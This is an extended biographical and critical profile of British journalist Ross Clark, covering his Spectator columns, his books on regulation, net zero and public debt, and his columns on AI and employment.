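# Ross Clark: his journalism, his books and his writing on artificial intelligence

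## Career at The Spectator and other papers

Ross Clark (born 1966) is a British journalist and author, best known for his work at The Spectator, a London weekly with conservative sympathies. He writes mostly about regulation, the economy and the cost of net zero, the UK's legal target, set in 2019, of emitting no more greenhouse gas by 2050 than it removes from the air. He usually takes the free-market view that competition and private choice tend to serve people better than state rules, subsidies or targets. He occasionally writes about artificial intelligence, in columns about jobs, government policy and electricity.

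Clark studied at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, and came to The Spectator through a competition. In 1989 the magazine gave him first prize in its Young Writer awards, out of more than 200 entries. Charles Moore, then the editor, judged it with his deputy, Dominic Lawson, and the literary editor, Mark Amory. The prize was £500 in cash, £500 in books and a three-month opportunity to write for the magazine. (In 2003 Clark complained in a letter to the Daily Telegraph that he had never had the lunch that went with it. There is no lunch in the printed list of prizes.)

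The winning entry was a dispatch from Corbin, Kentucky, titled *Cold War to Cold Store*. In it, Clark meets a Mr Klinger, whose family firm had grown rich on nuclear fallout shelters until Mikhail Gorbachev's friendly visit to Washington in December 1987 ended demand. Klinger then bought 200,000 hectolitres of surplus Californian wine, stored it in his old customers' shelters, and moved into frozen food. He hoped to fill his caverns with unsold American beef if Europe's ban on hormone-treated meat set off a trade war. The Spectator billed the piece as a report, though it is hard to know how much to believe. Clark writes that ten million homes had shelters, which would have been about one American household in nine, and one Alabama family had supposedly sold places in a ten-person shelter to 154 people. True or not, the piece has the deadpan tone of Clark's later columns and the same fondness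 for traders who make a living from the side effects of what governments do.

He then worked as a freelance, writing for the Daily Telegraph, the Sunday Telegraph and the Daily Mail, among others. By 2010 he was a leader writer at The Spectator and also had columns in the Mail on Sunday, the Daily Express and The Times. At The Times he often wrote the Thunderer, a slot for short signed polemics named after the paper's old nickname. In a 2007 column, Clark reported that a simplified VAT scheme for small firms, which Gordon Brown had introduced as Chancellor, was saving him several thousand pounds a year. According to The Spectator's current biography of him, Clark has spent three decades at the magazine. The figure is round, but it suggests that his steady work there began in the 1990s, some years after the prize.

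### Leaders and columns

Clark's work as a leader writer matters to anyone trying to establish what he thinks, because a leader is an unsigned editorial that states the publication's view. Columns are signed and give the writer's own view.

Letters to The Spectator show readers treating columns and leaders differently. Norman Pridmore (2002), in *Adult behaviour*, directed his objection to a column about smacking children at "Mr Ross Clark". The novelist Frederick Forsyth (2003), in *No votes in farming*, complained to the editor about "your leading article" and named no writer. He read it as blaming British farmers for the failure of the world trade talks in Cancún.

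Nothing ties Clark to that leader, though he had attacked European farm subsidies under his own name that same summer and the argument would have suited him. Even if he did draft it, he was putting the magazine's case, for which the editor is responsible. The same caution applies to any Spectator leader on net zero or AI that sounds like him, so only his signed work is evidence of his opinions.

### Banned Wagon and Globophobia

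In the late 1990s, soon after Tony Blair's Labour government took office, Clark began "Banned Wagon", a weekly column of a few hundred words on "the things our rulers want to prohibit".

Clark opened *Banned wagon* with a police pilot scheme in Coventry that required anyone buying a knife, even a fish knife, to leave a name and address with the shopkeeper. The police claimed that knife crime had fallen by 46 per cent in the first year. Clark thought this too good to be true, since the city already held millions of knives bought before the scheme began. He imagined a national Knife Registration Agency that would keep records of every penknife and employ the population of a small northern town.

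Clark has good reason to doubt the figure. A register of new purchases can do little about the knives already in kitchen drawers, so a drop of nearly half must have some other explanation, at least in part. The agency is a different sort of argument, because Clark attributes the wish for a national register to "some police chiefs and civil servants" without naming any, and the reader ends up laughing at a body he invented. He uses both methods in his later journalism, where checking an official number against common sense is usually more useful than pushing an official idea to its silliest conclusion.

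Some of the series was serious. In October 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, ministers proposed powers to hold terrorist suspects indefinitely and to arrest people for questioning without reasonable suspicion. In *Banned wagon*, Clark (2001) called this kind of lawmaking, done to satisfy public opinion, "the seed of despotism". He also defended bureaux de change, which officials had accused of laundering money, saying they gave the banks useful competition. His criticism of the detention proposal had lasting merit. Parliament did allow the indefinite detention of foreign suspects, and in 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled it incompatible with human rights law.

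The column's scope gradually widened beyond its title. In October 2002 a United Nations committee criticised Britain for failing to ban smacking, which prompted Clark (2002), in *Banned Wagon*, to tackle puritanism abroad as well as at home. By the following March the line under the heading had changed, and Clark (2003), in *Banned Wagon*, now offered a survey of "world restrictions on freedom and free trade". That autumn the heading became "Globophobia", and the column ran under that name until January 2005.

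When the United States proposed duties of between 28 and 46 per cent on Chinese television sets, Clark (2003), in *Globophobia*, remarked that China had thrown off socialism only to run into Western protectionism. Clark (2005), in *Globophobia*, also criticised "Fairtrade towns", which most of his readers probably thought harmless. About two dozen British towns had declared themselves Fairtrade, which meant that the council passed a resolution, ran a campaign and served Fairtrade tea and coffee at its meetings. Clark conceded that some Ethiopian coffee growers would gain, but objected that Fairtrade labels went almost entirely to crops from hot countries, such as bananas and cocoa, which do not compete with anything that subsidised European and American farmers grow. Kendal's councillors, he argued, could feel virtuous about bananas but would never ask the town to buy Argentine lamb instead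 of Cumbrian. He thought the real unfairness lay in the subsidies and tariffs that kept foreign food out.

That is a sharp point, and it holds whether or not one likes Fairtrade. He is less convincing when he adds that the scheme enriches one group of poor farmers at the expense of another. This may be true, but he gives no figures and doesn't explain how it would happen.

Clark followed "Globophobia" with a shorter-lived series, "Everyone benefits", in which he reprinted choice passages from government press releases. One release announced that a minister had visited the world darts championships to promote adult numeracy.

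### The 2010 manifesto and the Bastiat Prize

In March 2010, two months before a general election, Clark moved from mocking policy to proposing it in a book he wrote with Neil O'Brien, then director of the think tank Policy Exchange and later a Conservative MP. Charles Moore, who had helped to give Clark his prize in 1989, chaired the think tank's trustees. The book's subtitle was "A manifesto for whoever wins the election", so it was not any party's official programme, although its ideas were closest to those of the Conservatives.

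O’Brien and Clark (2010), in *The Renewal of Government*, start from the claim that Margaret Thatcher's revolution was only half finished. They imagine a Briton who left in the strikes of 1979 and comes home thirty years later. He sees private trains, cheap flights and phone shops, and concludes that the state has retreated. He is wrong, they argue, because the state had sold its companies but was spending a larger share of national income than in 1979, and it regulated far more. Their general remedy is to "swap central targets and controls for the right structures and incentives". In practice that meant an end to national pay bargaining in the public sector, more choice of school, looser planning rules and elected police commissioners. (England and Wales held their first elections for police commissioners in 2012.)

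A strict libertarian would object to much of the book. O'Brien and Clark want road pricing, a public infrastructure bank and new Development Corporations to promote large planned developments. They would also make universities publish their graduates' salaries. Simon Wolfson, the retailer who wrote the foreword, described the state they had in mind as smaller but "in some ways actually stronger". Because Clark wrote the book with O'Brien, it is better evidence of what he was willing to put his name to than of what he would have written alone.

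Clark criticised the government that followed. In March 2013, when George Osborne, the Conservative Chancellor, planned to underwrite £130 billion of mortgage debt, Clark accused him in a Thunderer column of making taxpayers run the same speculative risks that had caused the banking crisis.

That November he shared the Bastiat Prize with Lane Filler of the American newspaper Newsday. The prize is named after Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist who wrote a mock petition from candlemakers asking for protection against the sun. According to the Reason Foundation (2013), the American free-market think tank that awards it, the prize honours writing that best shows the importance of "individual liberty and free markets with originality, wit, and eloquence". The two winners split $15,000, the combined money for first and second place, and each received a pair of engraved crystal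 candlesticks, presumably a reference to the petition. Clark's appeal to the judges is easy to understand, because he argued against rules as Bastiat did, by following them to absurd conclusions.

Clark has also written two satires of environmental politics, *The Great Before* (2005) and *The Denial* (2020). His stage musical *Shot at Dawn* began as a workshop in a Camden theatre in 2012 and reached the Union Theatre in Southwark in 2015 as *The White Feather*. He wrote another musical, *The Perfect City*, with Martin Coslett. His non-fiction includes books on red tape, surveillance and net zero, and a new one on government debt. Policy Exchange has published his report against ESG investing, the practice of choosing shares by environmental, social and governance standards. He also writes a Substack newsletter as "Ross on Why?".

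### How far the libertarian label fits

People often call Clark a libertarian as well as a free-market writer. The terms overlap, but a libertarian opposes state interference in private conduct as much as in trade, and distrusts state power in general.

The stronger word fits the years around 2000 reasonably well. Besides the columns on knives and detention, The Spectator's *Banned wagon* (2000) argued against making kerb-crawling an arrestable offence, on the ground that societies have long found it better to tolerate prostitution than to ban it. When Michael Howard, the Conservative leader, promised to take Britain out of the 1951 refugee convention, Clark (2004), in *Globophobia*, agreed that people had abused the asylum system but called the policy "truly nasty" because it would let Britain send refugees back to places where their lives were in danger. A few months later, a Conservative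 MP, Patrick Mercer, proposed giving householders wider rights against burglars. Clark opposed that too, arguing that the law already allowed robust self-defence and that nobody needed a licence to kill.

These columns show that Clark is willing to annoy the Conservative party, which is different from departing from free-market views. The same is true of the piece that people might cite first as out of character. In February 2025 Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy prime minister, postponed some of that May's local elections for a year so that the government could reorganise the councils. Full Fact's *Angela Rayner didn’t ‘break the law’ by postponing some local elections* (2025) counted nine postponed elections and found that she had the legal power to delay them. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, said he had thought only dictators cancelled elections. Clark replied in *Sorry Nigel, but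 Rayner is right to delay local elections* that the delay would save money and free taxpayers from propping up unnecessary councils. He added that most of the councils were Conservative-controlled, so Rayner could hardly be accused of protecting her own side.

Clark sided with a Labour minister, but for a free-market reason, because fewer councils would cost less. If anything, his position fits the libertarian half of the label less well. A writer worried mainly about state power might have hesitated longer over ministers moving the date of an election, even lawfully and temporarily. Clark himself would perhaps have done so in 2001.

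Clark has also criticised businesses. In a 2005 column he argued that the private finance initiative, under which companies built and ran hospitals and schools in return for decades of public payments, let those companies prosper at the public's expense. In 2018 he accused big British firms of short-termism for backing Theresa May's draft Brexit deal. Neither column is hostile to markets. He was objecting to firms that made their money from the state in the first, and to firms that preferred predictable rules to freer trade in the second.

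Clark's independence from the Conservative party has limits, though. That same month, he also wrote that only a "people's vote", a second referendum on Brexit, could save the party. He wanted a looser relationship with the EU than May was offering, but he thought it even more urgent to keep Jeremy Corbyn's Labour party out of office.

Clark still defends civil liberties. In 2026 a magistrates' court convicted Sadiq Khan, the Labour mayor of London, of failing to pay road tax on a car that Khan said he did not own. Clark, no admirer of Khan's charges on older vehicles, called the conviction an outrage against justice. Another of his 2026 columns, about the shortage of building workers, showed less regard for individual choice. He said that the only solution was "eliminating the likes of gender studies courses" at universities and steering students towards bricklaying. The remark is partly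 a quip, but it conflicts with his position in 2010, when he and O'Brien wanted to set the universities free and let students choose their courses, which might well include gender studies, in a proper market.

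## Books and columns on regulation, public money and net zero

In most of his writing on policy, Clark takes a rule or a target, asks what it will cost and who will pay, looks for side effects, and compares the result with what ministers promised. He did this in October 2018 in a piece about pies that ran to a few hundred words.

Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, had proposed a limit of 695 calories for a pie and 928 for a pizza. In *Shrinking pizzas and pies isn’t the way to tackle obesity*, Clark asked why the pizza limit was 928 and not 927, and why people who like pies should get a smaller dinner than people who like pizza. He argued that one limit could hardly suit both an old lady who had spent the day playing whist and a tall teenager who had spent it playing rugby, and that greedy people would just buy two pies. He also argued that the food manufacturers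 the agency had consulted would benefit, because they would now get credit for selling less food for the same money, a trick that shoppers had complained about for years.

The joke about 927 could be made about any limit, including the speed limit. His two points about appetite also conflict, since a hungry teenager can buy a second pie as easily as a greedy one can. The argument about manufacturers is much better, because it explains why an industry might welcome a rule that looks like a punishment. Northern Quota, a student news site, also reported that officials had discussed the limits with the industry.

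Clark was less precise about the legal position, writing of "silly laws" when the limits were draft proposals that companies could ignore. The American legal blog Overlawyered quoted a press report saying so in *U.K.: “Pizzas must shrink or lose their toppings under Government anti-obesity plan”* (2018), though the same report mentioned that ministers had threatened tougher steps over similar targets for sweet foods.

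When a later government decided to extend the sugar tax to milkshakes, Clark focused on who would pay. In *Taxing milkshakes won’t solve the obesity crisis*, he argued that taxes on food fall hardest on the poor and that a lower sugar threshold would add an average of 18p to a litre of soft drink. He also mentioned that many manufacturers had already changed their recipes to avoid the tax, but this somewhat supports the case for it, since encouraging such changes was a large part of its purpose.

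### Rules, cameras and cash

Clark's first book was a guide to the history of Cambridgeshire (1996). In *How to Label a Goat* (2006), he argued that "silly rules and regulations" were strangling Britain. He made the same complaint in his weekly column, "Banned Wagon", but a book gave him room to address the combined effect of many rules instead of mocking them one at a time.

Clark turned from state prohibitions to state record-keeping in *The Road to Southend Pier* (2007), which describes "one man's struggle against the surveillance society". An American publisher reissued it in 2009 as *The Road to Big Brother*. Clark also wrote *A Broom Cupboard of One's Own* (2012), a short e-book on the housing crisis.

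*War Against Cash* (2017) warns of a "plot" to do away with notes and coins, which would leave people with less control over their own money. "Plot" is a strong word, since many shoppers switched to cards for convenience. The subject is also awkward for a free-market writer, because if shops and customers both prefer cards, keeping cash in use may require a rule. Parliament passed one in 2023, when it gave the financial regulator power to make banks maintain reasonable access to cash.

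### *Not Zero*

Clark's best-known book is *Not Zero* (2023). In the subtitle he calls net zero an "irrational target" that will "impoverish you", help China and still fail to save the planet. He accepts that the world is warming and that there are good reasons to cut emissions, but he objects to a legally binding deadline and would make it an aspiration instead.

In *Not Zero*, Clark argues that Britain can only meet its net zero target with technologies that do not exist or that nobody has tried on the necessary scale. The most important is a cheap way to store electricity for times when there is little wind or sun. He thinks a rigid timetable may also commit the country to the wrong technologies, and that the poor will suffer most from the cost. In an extract for the Daily Mail, he predicted that cars would become a luxury, with the wealthy driving on "pleasantly empty roads" while everyone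 else took the bus.

Clark also claims that the net zero target drives industry abroad. If a British steelworks closes and Britain imports steel from China instead, British emissions fall, but the world's may not. The UK's target covers only emissions on its own territory, so the closure counts as progress. This is Clark's best point about the target's design, and it holds even if net zero turns out to be cheap. But to show that the target has driven industry out, he would have to separate the effect of climate policy from other reasons factories move, such as cheaper labour and bigger markets.

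His other claim is that Britain is too small to matter. It produces less than one per cent of the world's emissions, so even reaching net zero would hardly change the climate. *OBR forecast for cost of impact of climate change on GDP*, from the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, gives the usual reply that the UK is among the biggest historical emitters. That may give Britain a duty to act, but it doesn't make British action more effective. A better answer is that countries with less than two per cent each together emit around a third of the total, and every one of them could use Clark's argument.

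Clark would say that other countries are not following Britain anyway. When Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement in January 2025, Clark wrote that MPs had been naive in 2019 to think that a British law would inspire other countries. He said Britain was "pretty well alone" in choosing to leave its oil and gas in the ground. However, Denmark stopped offering new licences in its part of the North Sea in 2020, though no very large producer has done the same.

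### Ward's criticism

The most detailed attack on the book came from Bob Ward, policy and communications director of the Grantham Research Institute on Climate Change at the London School of Economics. Ward campaigns for climate policy and criticises its opponents. In his Prospect review, *Church of hot air* (2023), he accused Clark of recycling the arguments of Nigel Lawson, the former Conservative Chancellor, and of picking or misreading numbers to suit his thesis.

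Three of Ward's examples concern figures that a reader can check:

- **Shale gas.** Clark wrote that Britain had 140 trillion cubic feet of it, enough for 47 years at current demand. That is the estimate for all the gas in the rock, and the scientists who made it expected companies to extract 10 per cent at most. On that basis the 47 years become fewer than five.
- **Insulation.** The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, had said that almost two-thirds of households could greatly improve their energy efficiency for about £1,000. Clark put a representative cost at more than £15,000, but he included a heat pump, which the committee had left out, and insulation for solid walls, which only 29 per cent of homes have.
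- **Solar farms.** Clark worried that they might cover 150,000 acres and threaten the food supply. That would be less than 0.4 per cent of the UK's agricultural land.

The shale figure is plainly wrong, and the error matters because Clark presents British gas as a resource the country has thrown away. The insulation case is less clear. Clark was wrong to compare his total with the committee's, but £1,000 of insulation doesn't bring a gas-heated house to zero emissions, and some owners will face a bill close to his total.

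Ward objects mainly to Clark's description of the 2050 date as arbitrary. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, found that the world would have to reach net zero carbon dioxide by about 2050 for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The committee based its recommendation for Britain's target on that work. So the date has a scientific basis, but the IPCC was writing about the whole world, and how fast one rich country should cut its emissions is partly a judgement about fairness.

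Clark also says that Parliament hardly scrutinised the target. When the Sunday Telegraph made the same complaint in a leader, Ward tried to refute it in an article, writing that the Commons had debated the change for about three hours over two days and the Lords for two and a half. Most people would probably think three hours rather short for a law that affects every boiler and car in the country.

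A disagreement about forecasts underlies these disputes. Clark trusts measurements of past weather and distrusts computer models of the future climate. In a 2020 column he wrote of climate predictions that the "only near certain thing is that they will all be wrong". But his own case also depends on forecasts, about the price of storage, the cost of running a car and even nuclear fusion, for which he has some hope. He gives no good reason for being so much more confident about these than about climate predictions.

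Ward conceded that policy on adapting to climate change is a mess, that official figures should cover international flights and shipping, and that Clark was right to draw attention to emissions from imports.

George Owers, editorial director of Clark's publisher, Swift Press, said in *Announcing Not Zero by Ross Clark* (2022) that his team had "assiduously fact-checked and stress-tested the book", which makes the shale figure more embarrassing. Clark has also answered the cruder charge that writers like him are in the pay of oil companies. In November 2022 he wrote that he had avoided direct investments in fossil fuel companies for several years so that nobody could accuse him of this. DeSmog, a website hostile to opponents of climate policy, counted 27 Telegraph pieces by Clark against climate science, policy or campaigners between April and October 2023, more than any other columnist wrote.

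### The Reeves column

On 29 January 2025 Rachel Reeves, the Labour Chancellor, said in a speech that there was no trade-off between economic growth and net zero. Clark replied the same day in *Is Rachel Reeves right that there is no trade-off*, the clearest short statement of his economic case on net zero.

Clark wrote that saving energy cuts costs, so efficiency and growth can go together. But cutting emissions to zero, he argued, means giving up fuels and processes that have made the world rich. If the alternatives were better and cheaper, people would adopt them without a target. Reeves could therefore be right only if the target led people to invent things they would not otherwise have invented. Clark saw little sign of this. China, without a legally binding target, had done the most to bring down the price of wind turbines and solar panels, partly, he noted, through forced labour. Green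 steel and cement remained expensive. UK FIRES, a publicly funded group of academics, had concluded that aviation faced "rapid contraction" because zero-emission flight would not arrive in time.

The step about adoption is weaker than it looks. A factory owner who burns coal does not pay for the damage the smoke does to others, so coal may remain cheaper for the owner even when it is more expensive for society. Buyers may also put off getting an electric car that would save them money because there are too few chargers. The example of China supports both sides of the argument, because German subsidies created much of the early demand for the panels that Chinese factories learned to make cheaply, and the Chinese state supported those factories heavily. According to researchers at Cambridge and the LSE, clean energy accounted for 40 per cent of China's economic growth in 2023.

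But none of this shows that Reeves was right, because a policy that is worth its cost still has a cost. Ward welcomed her "very important statement" on the day, but in the same comment, LSE's *Heathrow expansion should not proceed*, he opposed a third runway at Heathrow until the government could show how it fitted the net zero target. Reeves wanted the runway for growth and Ward wanted to stop it for the climate, which looks very much like a trade-off.

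Clark ended by asking how much growth the country was willing to give up.

### What the official estimates include

Official estimates of the cost of net zero have fallen sharply since Clark began writing about them. In March 2021 he discussed two, £50 billion a year from the Climate Change Committee and £70 billion from the business department, and thought even the higher figure was probably too low. In *The true cost of net zero* that August, Clark (2021) complained that the Treasury had still not published its own assessment and mentioned a leaked official estimate of £1 trillion.

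The committee now puts the average cost up to 2050 at about £4 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of GDP. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises a letter from the committee's chair, Nigel Topping, this is about £26 billion a year of investment minus £22 billion of savings. It covers households and businesses as well as the government. The committee's older estimate was for the year 2050 alone, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the committee used to expect a cost of one to two per cent of GDP in 2050, and it now expects a net saving from 2041, according to TransportXtra's *Reaching Net Zero by 2050 ‘cheaper than one fossil fuel crisis’*.

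The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official fiscal watchdog, gave a similar figure in July 2025, a net cost to the economy of £116 billion over 25 years. Evans (2025) reports in *OBR*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, that this was £204 billion less than the OBR had previously expected, because clean technology had fallen in price more quickly. The OBR took its figures from the committee, so its estimate isn't independent. It also leaves out the benefits of better health and avoided climate damage.

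The OBR also published a much larger figure, which opponents of net zero prefer. *OBR warns reaching net zero will cost UK £803billion*, from the Aberdeen and Grampian Chamber of Commerce, gives the cost to the public finances. Only about a third of that, £269 billion, is public investment. The rest is lost tax, mostly fuel duty that drivers of electric cars will not pay. This is a real loss to the Treasury, but for the country it is largely a transfer, because the drivers keep the money until the government taxes them in another way.

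Clark's case is strongest on the next few years. *Net Zero to cost Britain over £125bn by 2030* (Laleye, 2026) reported from the Climate Change Committee's own analysis that the annual cost would rise from about £15 billion in 2025 to more than £30 billion in 2029, before savings begin around 2040. An average over 25 years doesn't help a family that has to replace its boiler in 2029, and it doesn't show how the cost is divided between rich and poor. These figures contradict Reeves's claim. But the committee's analysis doesn't support "impoverish" either, because the net cost stayed between zero and 0.5 per cent of GDP a year when the committee varied its assumptions about fuel prices and technology costs.

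The benefits are harder to judge. The Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* puts them at 2.2 to 4.1 times the costs. The largest benefit is avoided climate damage, worth £40 billion to £130 billion in 2050. Evans reports that warming of 3°C could take 8 per cent off British GDP by the early 2070s. Britain cannot prevent that warming by itself, so these estimates depend on other countries cutting their emissions too, which gives Clark's point about Britain's size some force.

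Bloomberg's *Net Zero Costs Less Than One Fossil Fuel Shock, UK’s CCC Says* (2026) reports that the committee modelled a repeat of the 2022 gas crisis. It found that the average household's energy bill would rise by 59 per cent if Britain kept using fossil fuels, but by only 4 per cent if it continued to decarbonise. Protection from fuel prices is a better reply to Clark than climate damage, because Britain would benefit whatever China did.

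### Europe, ESG and the national debt

Clark has since widened his argument from one target to the whole economy. In *Far From EUtopia* he describes Britain and the EU as stuck in the same cycle of decline, though he thinks Britain is somewhat better placed to escape it. According to *EUtopia*, Mullender's review in the Political Quarterly, Clark's main evidence is that the American economy grew by 58 per cent between 2000 and 2022 while Europe's grew by 41 per cent, and that Western Europe's share of world output fell from 26.8 per cent in 1960 to 14.7 per cent in 2018. Clark blames excessive regulation and a model of democracy that lets individual rights hold back majorities. He also cites an estimate that three-quarters of the armoured brigades of NATO's European members had obsolete vehicles.

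The growth figures need adjusting for population, because America's grew much faster than Europe's, and that accounts for a good deal of the gap. Europe's falling share of world output is even weaker evidence, because East Asia's escape from poverty would have reduced that share even if Europe had done everything Clark wanted.

In *Corporate Cancel Culture*, his Policy Exchange report on ESG investing, Clark argues that costly rules on diversity and sustainability draw money away from successful companies, and that "ethical" funds deprive arms manufacturers of capital. A free-market writer can hardly object when investors choose to avoid arms shares with their own money. His complaint is stronger against regulators who push funds to avoid them, or managers who do so with other people's pensions. ESG may also have had less influence than he feared. In February 2025, under the headline "Britain's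 banks never cared about net zero", Clark reported that Barclays and NatWest had stopped tying senior bonuses to sustainability targets.

His latest book, *Britain is Bust* (Clark, 2026), is about the national debt. Swift Press published it on 10 September 2026 under its Forum imprint. Clark starts from debt interest of well over £100 billion a year, more than the government spends on either education or defence, and asks whether the market panic after the 2022 mini-budget was an early sign of something worse. He argues that Britain can cut spending now or wait for the bond markets to force deeper cuts, as they did in Greece after 2010.

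The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) gives him considerable support. In almost all its scenarios for the next 50 years, the public finances eventually become unsustainable, and the OBR agrees that acting early would cost much less than acting late. But it does not predict a crisis soon, and it warns that the scenarios are not forecasts.

The OBR also projects that public investment in net zero, which Clark campaigns against, will add much less to spending than health or the state pension. In its main scenario, health spending rises from 8 to 13 per cent of GDP by 2075-76 and the state pension from 5 to about 9 per cent. Public investment in net zero adds about half a per cent at first and nothing after 2050.

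## Columns on AI, jobs and the AI Safety Summit

In *Will Artificial Intelligence put my job at risk?*, Clark admitted that he used to feel smug when plumbers and bricklayers complained that Eastern European migrants were taking their work. He reasoned that a Pole could lay bricks but couldn't write good English unless he was Joseph Conrad, so a columnist's job was safe. Then he thought of artificial intelligence, and pictured a salesman, or a sales robot, offering "Mr Nelson" (Fraser Nelson, then editor of The Spectator) a machine that wrote articles to order. Nelson would type in a subject, choose a length and pick a viewpoint from a list that included "standard Conservative viewpoint", "slightly loopy" and "Rod Liddle", another of the magazine's columnists.

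The column is undated, but it advertises a Spectator debate on Wednesday 18 June, and during Nelson's editorship 18 June fell on a Wednesday only in 2014. Jamie Bartlett, one of the speakers, wrote a companion post dated 6 June 2014. Clark was therefore joking about a writing machine more than eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Clark argued that good English had protected him much as a tariff protects a manufacturer, and that software could get round that protection. He thought other professionals were in the same position. He cited a Wired report on AI that helped doctors diagnose difficult conditions, and predicted that it would not eliminate doctors but "might well reduce their numbers". He expected lawyers, accountants and bankers to follow. Technology had been removing blue-collar jobs for 200 years, he wrote, and would probably remove white-collar ones over the next century.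 Clark, who had spent years attacking subsidies for farmers, did not ask for any protection.

One magazine report is thin evidence for a forecast about a century, though Clark's piece was partly an advertisement for a debate. On medicine, he was right about what machines could do but has so far been wrong about the demand for doctors. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its diagnostic system got 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases right, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. Yet the NHS in England employs far more doctors than it did in 2014. Software can do part of a job, even the most intellectually demanding part, without reducing the number of people a hospital wants to hire.

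The joke about the writing machine has aged better. In the Spectator article *AI has taken my job*, Bagwell (2026) wrote that a women's magazine had dropped him because its in-house team would use AI tools to compile future editions. He had published more than 300 short stories in such magazines over 15 years. A few months earlier, he had asked ChatGPT for a funny 700-word love story with a satisfying ending, and he thought the result was as good as any he had written.

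### BT and the argument from history

In May 2023 the telecoms company BT announced that it would cut up to 55,000 of its 130,000 jobs by the end of the decade and replace 10,000 of them with AI. Clark responded in *BT replacing jobs with AI is nothing to be scared of*, taking a much more cheerful line than he had in 2014. He accepted that AI could in theory wipe out his own job too, but he had read ChatGPT's attempts at journalism and was not "quaking in [his] boots just yet".

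Clark argued mainly from history. For two centuries people had expected new technology, from threshing machines to the internet, to leave an unemployed underclass, yet employment had kept reaching new highs. He attributed this to technology freeing workers to do other things. If Britain still needed large numbers of people to plant and harvest turnips, it would have nobody to spare for developing computer games. He concluded that AI would take many jobs and create others "of which we currently have no conception".

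He also thought British firms had invested too little in labour-saving technology for 15 years, and that productivity had suffered. He couldn't see why anyone would prefer the old system if AI could spare BT's customers long calls to distant call centres. This is a fair answer to people who want to preserve jobs only because someone currently does them.

The argument from history needs more care, because a country with a growing population can reach record employment while a smaller share of its people work. The total also doesn't show what happens to workers displaced by machines. Handloom weavers' pay fell for decades as power looms spread, and the prospect of railway jobs for their grandchildren would have been little comfort to them.

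AI also differs from a threshing machine, which took over only threshing and left people free to do other work. AI can look for faults in a telephone network and write the code for a computer game, so some of the new jobs that Clark expects may go to AI as well. There is no past example of a machine that could also do the jobs that displaced workers moved into.

### The AI Safety Summit

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*, 28 governments signed a declaration acknowledging potentially catastrophic risks, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced an agreement allowing governments to test eight leading companies' models before release. The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) reported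 that Musk told Sunak there "will come a point where no job is needed".

Clark does not appear to have written a signed column about the summit, AI regulation or the danger of AI escaping human control, although his many articles for the Telegraph and the Mail may include one. His general dislike of rules is weak evidence of what he would say about the agreement on testing, because it was voluntary and is usually defended with arguments about catastrophe rather than economics.

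Musk's remark bears on what Clark had written about BT. Taylor (2023) quotes Musk's reason in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*: "the AI will be able to do everything". If that came true, no work would be left that only people could do, and Clark's history would be a poor guide.

Clark's optimism might still be partly justified. Computing power is limited, so companies would use AI where it earned them most and might still pay people to do the rest. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it explains why a busy lawyer who types fast still employs a typist. But it protects jobs better than wages, because if AI became cheap enough, people might have to accept pay too low to live on in order to compete.

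### The American payroll figures

In October 2025 Amazon announced that it would cut 14,000 white-collar jobs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Amazon had cited AI, as had JPMorgan and Walmart, which planned to slow hiring. Clark replied that week in The Spectator with *Has the AI jobs bloodbath finally arrived?* (2025).

He began with the news that Amazon and UPS had "each just cut 14,000 jobs". The Spectator's American edition, which lists the column under his name, said that both had replaced those jobs with AI. UPS had actually taken 22 months to cut its 14,000 management jobs, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Naked Capitalism (2025) quotes. That would have helped Clark's case, as would a statement that week by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, that his company's cuts had more to do with its culture than with AI.

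Clark argued that the losses did not appear in the national totals. American employers had added 22,000 payroll jobs in August and 1.466 million over twelve months. He called this "a remarkably dry bloodbath". Professional and business services had lost 55,000 jobs, but private education and health services had gained 862,000, although people had predicted mass redundancies there too. Manufacturing had done worst, losing 78,000 jobs, which Clark said reflected poorly on Donald Trump's tariffs.

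Clark was right to check a frightening story against the job totals, but those totals were shaky. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had warned that its count for March 2025 was probably 911,000 too high, which put a good part of Clark's 1.466 million in doubt. It later revised August's small gain to a small loss. In March 2026, *The unexpected 92,000 drop in payrolls is a clue* (Tully, 2026) described an outright fall. One month's figures don't show whether AI is destroying jobs, but the American labour market was clearly weaker than Clark believed.

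The breakdown by industry supports Clark's argument less than it seems to. Most of the jobs in "private education and health services" are in health and social care, and many consist of washing, lifting and feeding people. Their growth is a reason to doubt that AI will soon replace hospital staff, but it is very weak evidence about accountants. The fall in professional services is a better test, and Clark could have stressed how small it was, since 55,000 jobs are only about a quarter of one per cent of that industry.

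In the same column he called it "received wisdom" that AI would do to the professions what machinery had done to farm and factory workers. He had said much the same himself in 2014. He was also a little more cautious than in the BT column, where he had said AI would "be no different" from earlier inventions. Now he wrote that if AI did destroy more jobs than it created, it would be the first technology to do so.

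Clark did allow for one difference, which was that AI was starting to take over the work of the programmers who had built it. He advised anyone not at the forefront of coding to watch their phone for an automated redundancy notice. This damages his argument more than he seems to have noticed, because in 2023 he had used computer game developers to show where displaced workers go, and two years later he was warning coders that AI threatened their jobs.

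A few months later, established programmers were doing well, at least in Britain. City AM's *Are we facing an AI jobs apocalypse?* reported that two-thirds of technology workers had received a pay rise in the previous twelve months. It also cited a finding by the recruitment firm Robert Half that 56 per cent of British firms planned to expand their technology teams in the first half of 2026.

### Employment law or AI

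In *Don’t blame AI for this jobs bloodbath*, published in The Spectator on 16 February 2026, Clark blamed the government for Britain's loss of 171,000 payrolled jobs in the year to November. Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, had suggested that the government was discussing a universal basic income for people who lost their work to AI. Clark thought ministers were glad to be able to blame AI for the job losses.

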